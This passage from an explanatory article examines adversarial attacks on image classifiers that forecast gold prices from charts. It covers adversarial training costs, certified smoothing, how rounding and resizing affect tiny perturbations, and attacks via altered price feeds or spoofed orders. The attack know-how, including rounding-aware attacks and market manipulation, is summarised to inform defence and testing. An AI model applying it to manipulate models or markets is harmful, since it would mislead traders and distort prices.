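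The shortcut can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unchanged picture, the network reached 85.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% under PGD. Starting from a random point failed the same way if the step was too large. They call this "catastrophic overfitting": the network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but suddenly loses its resistance to PGD. Networks trained this way therefore need to be tested against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

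In the debate over accuracy and robustness, "free" means that a network becomes robust without losing clean accuracy. "Free" training does not meet this definition, because it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine percentage points. The theorem described earlier shows that such a loss is unavoidable for some tasks, but not how large it is for real pictures and small budgets.

### The cost at a sixth of a level

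The best evidence on small budgets comes from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. To test whether robust networks become more alike, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks adversarially trained at several budgets, including a very small one.

Their budget, ε = 0.25, limits the Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of the whole perturbation, not the change to each pixel. The network receives an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 colour values. An attack that spreads its change evenly moves each value by 0.25/√150,528 of its full range, or about 0.16 intensity levels. The table shows accuracy with and without an attack of this size.

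| Network | Classes | Natural: clean | Natural: attacked | Trained at 0.25: clean | Trained at 0.25: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 79.3% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 100 | 83.3% | 57.5% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 82.5% | 41.4% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 69.8% | 20.3% | 67.4% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 26.0% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
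| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 1,000 | 77.9% | 32.7% | 77.1% | 72.8% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose by almost 28 percentage points. Its clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. With all 1,000 classes, every network in the table gained about 40 points under attack and lost some clean accuracy, at most 2.4 points.

A network that withstands all perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25 also withstands an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16 levels, because every change of up to 0.16 levels per colour value falls within that length. The Euclidean limit allows uneven changes too, such as moving a single colour value by 64 levels and leaving the rest alone.

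The same reasoning gives an estimate for a quarter of a level. Changing all 150,528 values by that much gives a perturbation of length 0.38, which is within the study's next budget, 0.5. The ResNet-50 trained at 0.5 on 100 classes had 77.2% clean accuracy and at most 68.4% under attack. On these photographs, training for resistance to quarter-level changes therefore lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

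Training with a larger budget lowers clean accuracy more. When Klabunde and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at length 1, its clean accuracy on 100 classes fell to 74.3%. At length 3, which averages about two levels per value, it fell to 69.9%. The same length lowers accuracy more on smaller images, because it is spread over fewer values. On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.25 averages 1.15 levels per value, and training at that length lowered clean accuracy by two to six points for six of the seven networks and by 11 for the other.

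### Two to four levels

ResNet-50 loses far more clean accuracy at larger budgets. The naturally trained version in the table above was right on 75.8% of clean photographs. After training with the fast method of Wong and colleagues against changes of up to two levels, it was right on 60.9% of clean photographs and 43.4% under attack. With a budget of four levels, those figures were 55.5% and 30.2%. Longer training with the "free" method gave clean accuracies of 64.4% and 60.4% at the two budgets, with almost the same accuracy under attack as the fast method.

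Newer networks do much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four networks trained and tested at four levels. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in February 2025.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
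| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L is robust, and it is more accurate on clean photographs than the natural ResNet-50. But it has nearly eight times as many parameters, and the attack still lowered its accuracy by 17 points. On ImageNet-100, the ResNet-50 trained at length 0.25 lost fewer than six points.

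Architecture and pretraining therefore matter a good deal once a network trains against attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) separated several of these effects at four levels. They started with a small ConvNeXt whose first layer they had replaced with a short series of convolutions.

| Change to the training, added in turn | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
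|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, simple cropping | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from a naturally trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Distort and mix the training pictures heavily | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| Train for 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

None of these changes lowered clean accuracy, and together they raised both scores. Poor training, rather than robustness itself, therefore caused some of the accuracy loss in earlier robust networks. Training with the heavy distortion failed from random weights but worked from a naturally trained network. Starting from a network pretrained on a larger set of photographs gave no further benefit.

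Robustness carries over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of images. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares four versions of CLIP adversarially trained on a single set of small photographs. With a budget of four intensity levels, their average accuracy on 15 other image sets was between 2.3% and 8.7%. Three of the four got no satellite images right at that budget. A model made robust on photographs therefore can't be relied on to be robust on gold charts, though it might still be a better starting point than an ordinary model.

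Robust networks also don't necessarily classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues built 1,008 images that pairs of robust networks classified differently and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Why a near-chance forecaster is a harder case

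Losing two percentage points of accuracy is a small change for a network that classifies three quarters of its photographs correctly. Ma's ResNet-18 was right about 54% of the time on indicators, only four points better than guessing. If it lost the 2.4 points that ResNet-18 lost on ImageNet, it would lose more than half of that advantage. A test on 279 days couldn't reliably detect a loss that small.

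Adversarial training could also remove the skill altogether. Suppose a network gives its answer a probability of 54% every day and is right 54% of the time. Its average loss is 0.690. A network that always gives both answers 50% has a loss of 0.693, and no attack can raise it. If an attack within the budget raises the skilled network's loss by more than the 0.003 difference, adversarial training favours the network that always answers 50%.

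An attack can raise the loss that much by closing only about 4% of the 0.16 gap between the skilled network's two outputs. The network can therefore have a worse adversarial loss than a coin toss even when the attack is far from changing any of its answers. Real networks are more confident, so the numbers would differ, but learning a weak signal lowers the loss only slightly, and a small adversarial penalty is enough to cancel that gain.

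The candlestick study found no loss of clean accuracy, but its patterns follow fixed rules and its training used random changes. Training Ma's networks at a quarter of an intensity level and comparing their clean scores over several test periods would test more directly whether robustness lowers clean accuracy.

### A guarantee by majority vote

A network that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a better one. To address this, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. They then run the network on all the copies and return the most common answer.

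They proved that small changes can't alter the result if the winner's share of the vote is large enough. For two classes, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of all possible noisy copies on which the network gives the winning answer. The vote stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2.3 for 99%. The formula applies to any network design.

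If an attack moves every pixel of a gold chart by a quarter of a level, the length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{65{,}536} \times \frac{0.25}{255} = 256 \times \frac{0.25}{255} \approx 0.251 .$$

With noise of standard deviation 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) has to be just over 1, so the winning answer needs about 84% of the vote.

The proof imagines the worst network that could have produced a given vote. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the cloud before the shift largely overlaps the cloud after it. The winner's share can therefore fall only so far, to

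$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) .$$

The quarter-level attack can reduce a 90% vote share to 61% at worst, which still wins, but it can reduce an 80% share to 44%, which loses. The next table converts vote shares into guaranteed budgets for a gold chart, with the same noise.

| Share of the vote | Guaranteed budget in intensity levels |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.13 |
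| 84% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |

Nobody can run a network on every possible noisy copy, so the software estimates the share from a sample and allows for sampling error. If "rise" gets 900 of 1,000 votes, for example, the true share is at least about 87% with 99.9% confidence. That is enough here, but checking a single chart takes 1,000 runs of the network.

The noise also lowers accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 intensity levels, hundreds of times larger than the change it guards against, and the network has to classify images with this noise added. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 67% clean accuracy with this noise, and could guarantee a correct answer on 49% of photographs for any change of length up to 0.5. For the same length and the same 1,000 classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 73.2% clean accuracy and 64.2% accuracy under attack, but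 no guarantee.

Stronger noise lowers the share of the vote that a guarantee requires. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a gold chart would need only 69% of the vote. But stronger noise also makes the images harder to classify, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 57%.

If a forecaster's accuracy were close to chance and its outputs reflected that uncertainty, its prediction would rarely get 84% of the votes. On most days the outputs would be near the boundary between "rise" and "fall", and the noise would move them back and forth across it. If the votes split 55 to 45, the guarantee covers changes of only up to 0.03 levels.

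The charts might still be readable under noise, though, because each value in an indicator picture covers about 290 pixels, and averaging over them reduces noise of 64 levels to about four. A simple rule, such as predicting a rise whenever the last closing price is above its recent average, could produce nearly unanimous votes on most days and still be right barely half the time. A network that always predicts a rise would produce unanimous votes every day, and its MCC would be zero.

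## What do these results mean for someone who uses a chart model?

Someone who uses a chart model often can't retrain it, but can usually control how images reach it. This helps against changes of a quarter of an intensity level, because an ordinary image file can't store them.

### Which changes survive in a file

Software that saves an 8-bit picture must remove any fractions of a level. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods, including rounding to the nearest whole number and dropping the decimal part. The table shows the result of each of these two methods for a pixel that started at 128.

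| Change | New value | After rounding | After cutting off the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 128.25 | 128 | 128 |
| −0.25 | 127.75 | 128 | 127 |
| +0.75 | 128.75 | 129 | 128 |
| −0.75 | 127.25 | 127 | 127 |
| +1 | 129 | 129 | 129 |
| −1 | 127 | 127 | 127 |

Rounding removes every change smaller than half a level, turns changes between half a level and one level into whole-level changes, and leaves whole-level changes intact. Whether it removes a change of exactly half a level depends on how the software breaks ties.

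Cutting off the fraction can make an attack stronger, because it erases upward changes of a quarter of a level but turns downward ones into whole levels. If half the pixels move down, the average change per pixel doubles from a quarter of a level to half a level.

On a chart drawn in pure black and white, about half the pixels may be unable to change in the direction that raises the loss, because black pixels can only brighten and white ones can only darken.

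Whether a file can store changes smaller than one level also depends on its format. JPEG and BMP files normally use 8 bits per colour channel, as do most PNG files. A 16-bit PNG divides each ordinary level into 257 finer steps, so it can hold a quarter-level change almost exactly. TIFF and OpenEXR files can store fractional values directly.

### Attacks that allow for rounding

Rounding weakens attacks most when they don't account for it. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects attacks that change pixels by 10% of the brightness range, but matters for changes as small as theirs. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired the finished picture.

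*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that rounds the picture after every step of its search, so later steps can make up for what rounding lost. The attack also lengthens any step that rounding would otherwise erase.

A step can vanish because it is spread over so many values. Their pictures for Inception v3 have 268,203 colour values each. A step with a Euclidean length of 0.1 in a random direction moves a typical value by about 0.05 levels, so almost every value rounds back to where it was. For a much longer perturbation, rounding adds a little error instead. If the length before rounding is ρ and there are n values, the expected squared length afterwards is about

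$$\rho^2 + \frac{n}{12 \times 255^2} .$$

The second term is 0.34 for these pictures, so a perturbation of length 3 grows only to 3.06.

Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each attack, the table shows the share of correctly classified photographs that it could make the model misclassify with a perturbation of length 1 or less. A perturbation of length 1 changes each colour value by about half a level on average.

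| Attack | Success without rounding | Success with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a Euclidean limit | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 23% | 0% |
| DDN, which rounds at every step | 99% | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for fewer steps here than it usually needs. Even so, anyone who tested only with the first two attacks would wrongly conclude that saving the pictures had made the network robust.

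Zhang and colleagues' attack needed a perturbation with an average length of 0.28 with rounding and 0.16 without. Every changed value in a rounded picture moves by at least one level, so a perturbation of length 0.28 can change at most about 5,100 values, or 2% of the total.

The same approach should work on gold charts. Where a network is nearly linear, changing the quarter of the pixels with the steepest gradients by a whole level has at least as much effect as changing every pixel by a quarter of a level. An attacker who can reverse a model's answer with quarter-level changes could therefore probably also reverse it by changing at most 16,384 of a chart's 65,536 pixels by one level each. An ordinary image file would store those whole-level changes exactly.

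Zhu and colleagues use gradients to decide whether to round each fraction up or down. In tests on ten models with fourteen attacks, this method preserved the attacks better than ordinary rounding did.

### Fractions that appear after loading

A network's input can contain fractional intensity levels even when the image file stores only whole ones. Suppose the software shrinks a 512-by-512 chart to 256 by 256 by averaging each block of four pixels. Raising one of those pixels by one level in the file raises the average by a quarter of a level. Changing the file can therefore change the network's input by less than one level, if the stored image is larger than the input and the software keeps the fractions.

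Whether resizing keeps fractions of an intensity level depends on the software. Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, normally returns whole levels when it resizes an 8-bit picture. PyTorch's resizing function, one of several compared in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), works on arrays of numbers and can keep fractions.

Many pipelines apply a second rescaling, called normalisation, which shifts the values off the grid of whole levels. A protective rounding step therefore belongs after resizing and before normalisation. It can't stop someone who can change the array after that point.

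Resizing can also hide changes from a network. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes pairs of different pictures that become identical when a vision-language model's software shrinks them. The basic pattern raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, leaving their average unchanged. In a test with 200 pictures resized to 896 by 896 pixels, the method produced such pairs for 48 pictures with changes of 20 levels and for 94 with changes of five levels. Each pair depends on the resizing method, and none of the 200 pictures suited the technique at its original size. Still, anyone who needs to know what a network received should save the array that enters it as well as the image file.

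### Can rounding protect a chart?

Rounding to the nearest level would have cancelled Ma's quarter-level attack at no cost in clean accuracy, but whole-level changes pass straight through.

If software draws a chart in only a few shades, the chart can tolerate much coarser rounding than a photograph. When the permitted shades are Δ levels apart, rounding each pixel to the nearest one removes every change smaller than Δ/2.

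| Evenly spaced shades in the chart | Gap between shades | Removes every change smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 255 levels | 127.5 levels |
| 4 | 85 levels | 42.5 levels |
| 16 | 17 levels | 8.5 levels |
| 256 | 1 level | 0.5 levels |

This is guaranteed even against an attacker who knows about the rounding, because the network receives exactly the same picture with or without the attack.

The guarantee requires every clean pixel to have one of the permitted shades. Anti-aliasing, which smooths lines by giving their edges intermediate greys, breaks this condition. If a black-and-white threshold lies between 127 and 128, raising an edge pixel from 127 to 128 turns it from black to white, so a one-level change becomes a 255-level change. The safest approach is to turn anti-aliasing off and train the network on charts drawn the same way.

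Photographs contain so many shades that some pixels always lie near a rounding threshold, and attackers have beaten defences that rely on rounding pixel values. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues, 2020) describes two such failures. One defence reduced the number of bits per pixel before classification. It looked strong because a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so gradient attacks received no useful direction. Attackers can get round this by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the gradient. The other, feature squeezing, compared the network's outputs for a picture and a coarser copy, and flagged large differences. Attackers who knew about this check made pictures that passed it.

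Addepalli and colleagues use coarse pictures during training instead. Their loss adds a penalty when the network's outputs for a picture x and its coarse copy q(x) differ:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda\, \|g(x) - g(q(x))\|_2^2 ,$$

where g is the network's output before it becomes probabilities. A little random noise before the rounding keeps pixels near a threshold from always falling on the same side. This made networks considerably more robust than natural training did, without the cost of generating attacks, although adversarial training still gave the best results.

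Developers often round a network's internal values to save memory and computing time. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that this can make attacks more damaging, because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers until it pushes values across rounding thresholds. Rounding a CIFAR-10 network's internal values to 4 bits lowered its clean accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.9%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 19.0%. Anyone who compresses a chart model this way should test its robustness again, because robustness may fall even when clean accuracy barely changes.

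### Who could make the change?

If users draw the charts themselves from price data, an outsider has no picture to alter and would need access to their software, the data feed or the market to attack the model.

*Targeted Manipulation* (2025) assumes that the attacker can obtain a forecasting model's gradients and may have malware on the victim's device. An attacker with that much access often wouldn't need a subtle perturbation, since the malware might be able to change the forecast itself. A perturbation could still help if the attacker wants the model's records to look normal. Altered pixels are a more realistic worry for services that accept chart images from other people.

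Someone who can change only prices has much less control over individual pixels. If a 256-pixel-high chart covers a price range of 5%, each row represents about 0.02%, so changing a price by that amount moves a mark by one row. A few pixels may switch between black and white, while most stay the same. In an indicator picture, a changed price changes whole blocks of pixels together. Neither change resembles an attack that moves every pixel independently by a quarter of a level, so Ma's results can't show how robust the networks are to altered prices.

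*Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020) tested changes that correspond to real price series. It perturbed candlestick data in the same way as the later study described above, but by up to 20% at a time instead of 1%. The attack changed the model's answer on 64% of the examples, with rates from 40% to 88% for individual patterns, though some of the altered series may no longer have contained the original pattern.

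In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues used FGSM to attack a network that recommended buying or selling Google shares based on 30 daily price changes. The network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72 when the attack could alter each entry by up to the average daily change. Changing one entry by about twice that amount lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) about half as much as attacking all 30 did. These changes are as large as ordinary price movements, so we can learn little from these results about tiny perturbations. The attack also requires access to the network's internals, which Gallagher and colleagues suggest an insider or a thief could obtain.

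The price-feed attack by Nehemya and colleagues needed far smaller changes. They imagined the attacker as a dishonest or hacked broker, or someone who intercepts the data on its way to a trading program. One fixed pattern of changes, averaging 0.02% of the share price, made three kinds of network predict a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Random changes of the same size altered the proportion of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. For shares worth about $141, the average change was less than four cents.

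The attacker didn't need the target network. For IBM and Apple shares, patterns computed on one network produced the chosen prediction on the other two in 93% to 95% of cases. All three networks shared the code that prepared their inputs, which Nehemya and colleagues think explains much of the transfer. A trader who prepares inputs differently might be safer.

Comparing prices from several brokers would expose a single altered feed, but it costs money, and fast-moving feeds often disagree even when no one has tampered with them. Retraining on perturbed data worked less well. When 40% of the retraining data was perturbed, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but the network's accuracy on clean data also fell from nearly 70% to just under 60%, which removed about half of its advantage over guessing.

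An attacker can place orders without access to anyone's computer. Goldblum and colleagues simulated an attack on Ford shares using past data, assuming that other traders don't react. The attacker needed about $24,000 on average to place the orders and lost less than a dollar on average, before fees. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, known as spoofing, is illegal in the United States.

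Market rules can limit an attack much as rounding limits pixel changes. Orders had to be for whole shares, which cost about $180 each for Nvidia and $9 for Ford. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, so each extra share was a proportionally larger change. The attack lowered a similar network's accuracy by eight percentage points on Nvidia and 29 on Ford.

Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Black Tuesday Attack* that an attacker could go further and crash a market. The attacker would train a forecasting model on public data, find small price changes that make it predict a fall, and then trade to cause those changes. If other firms' models also predicted a fall, their selling could make the prediction come true. The paper describes what may be possible without giving a detailed implementation, and its argument depends heavily on attacks working across separately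 built models. The transfer results on price feeds give the argument some support. For the smallest changes, the CIFAR-10 results count against it, because they are evidence that most one-level attacks exploit quirks of a single network.

### Changes that nobody intends

Most users are more likely to encounter pixel changes from a software update than from an attacker. Different programs can produce different pixels from the same file, and the differences can be far larger than a quarter of an intensity level.

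Thin lines are especially sensitive to resizing. Suppose a program halves the size of a white chart that contains a black line one pixel wide. The line becomes mid-grey if the program averages neighbouring pixels, but either stays black or disappears if it keeps every second pixel. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports an extreme example in which Pillow turned a small test pattern completely black and OpenCV, another common library, turned it completely white, using nominally the same method. The effect on real photographs was less obvious but still enough to cause wrong predictions.

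Libraries also differ in how they smooth a picture before shrinking it. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow and JAX widen their averaging area as the picture gets smaller, and so does PyTorch with its anti-aliasing option on. Two of OpenCV's methods keep the area fixed, so they can skip fine detail. In the paper's tests, classification results depended on the resizing software, but the tests didn't show that classifiers are exceptionally fragile to these differences.

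The pixel values a model receives can depend on the software that opens the file. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) shows Pillow and OpenCV decoding the same JPEG into different values, and notes that TensorFlow's default decoding method varied between systems. JPEG compression also discards information by rounding the numbers that describe each 8-by-8 block of pixels, which can leave faint ripples around sharp lines. PNG compression is lossless, so it doesn't cause these ripples.

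Accidental changes are not aimed at the model's weaknesses, so most of their small effects should cancel out, as the effects of random noise do. But they can closely follow the lines of a chart, which makes them more harmful than independent noise on every pixel. How much they affect gold-chart models is unknown.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem in a model close to chance. Suppose a model was right 54% of the time, and a software update reverses 10% of its answers at random. Over 279 days, about 28 predictions change, of which 15 go from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but counting the changed predictions shows that one trade in ten has changed direction.

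### Vision-language models that read charts

Many people now give charts to general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. Reading a value off a chart is a different task from forecasting a price, and it has a correct answer that a user can check.

*Losing the Plot* (2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet on damaged and partly covered charts. The models did well on clean charts and factual questions, but their accuracy fell significantly when the charts were degraded or the questions required more reasoning. They sometimes invented values, misread trends or confused one item with another. *CHAOS* (2025) is broader, testing ten kinds of change to the picture and five to the wording of the question. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 results may overstate the problem today.

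*Chartographer* (2026) checks whether a model's answers depend on the data shown in a chart. It reconstructs the data and drawing code behind a chart, changes the data that determine the answer, redraws the chart in the same style and calculates the new correct answer. A model that got the original answer right by relying on a familiar chart or guessing would tend to fail when the data change.

These tests use visible damage or different data, so they can't show how a model responds to calculated changes smaller than one intensity level. Some of these models use CLIP-based encoders, which can be fragile to changes that small, but an outsider can't directly calculate the gradients of a closed model. A user who already has the numbers behind a chart can avoid much of the risk by giving the model those numbers as text.

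### Tests a user can run

Someone with a chart model's weights can start by attacking it at several budgets, for example 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 levels, and plotting the share of predictions that change at each one. The attack should push each prediction away from the model's own answer rather than the true label, so that it doesn't require knowing the future. If the share falls as the budget grows, the attack is too weak. Running a second attack with a margin-based loss guards against the stalled gradients that can make PGD fail.

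The clean and attacked scores should come from the same trained copy of the network. In the gold study, the small early-fusion network had an average clean MCC of 0.089, with a reported variation of 0.043 between training runs. If the two scores came from different copies, the variation between runs could easily be mistaken for a drop caused by the attack.

Random noise should have the same budgets as the attack, with each pixel moved up or down at random by the full amount. If noise changes almost as many predictions as the attack, the model is unstable even without an attacker. If one draw of noise changes none of 279 predictions, the true rate at which such noise changes predictions is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence, provided the days are roughly independent.

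A whole-level attack tests whether the model still fails when the altered image is saved to a file. The user restricts every change to whole levels, saves the picture as an 8-bit PNG and loads it through the software that handles real charts. If the model fails on smaller changes but not on the saved file, rounding its input to whole levels may be enough to fix the problem. If it still fails, it can be attacked through any image file it accepts.

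A user can test how a model handles accidental changes by redrawing the same data with another library, a slightly different line width or anti-aliasing switched off, and counting the predictions that change. It is best to start with small differences that a software update could cause, since a model trained on one chart style may fail on a very different style just from being unfamiliar with it. Changing the data as well shows whether the model responds to the prices at all, because a model that always predicts a rise would pass every stability test.

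Reversing every prediction multiplies the clean MCC by −1, which gives a useful baseline for an attacker who controls the model but can't forecast the market. Any score well below that baseline means the attack used knowledge of the outcomes.
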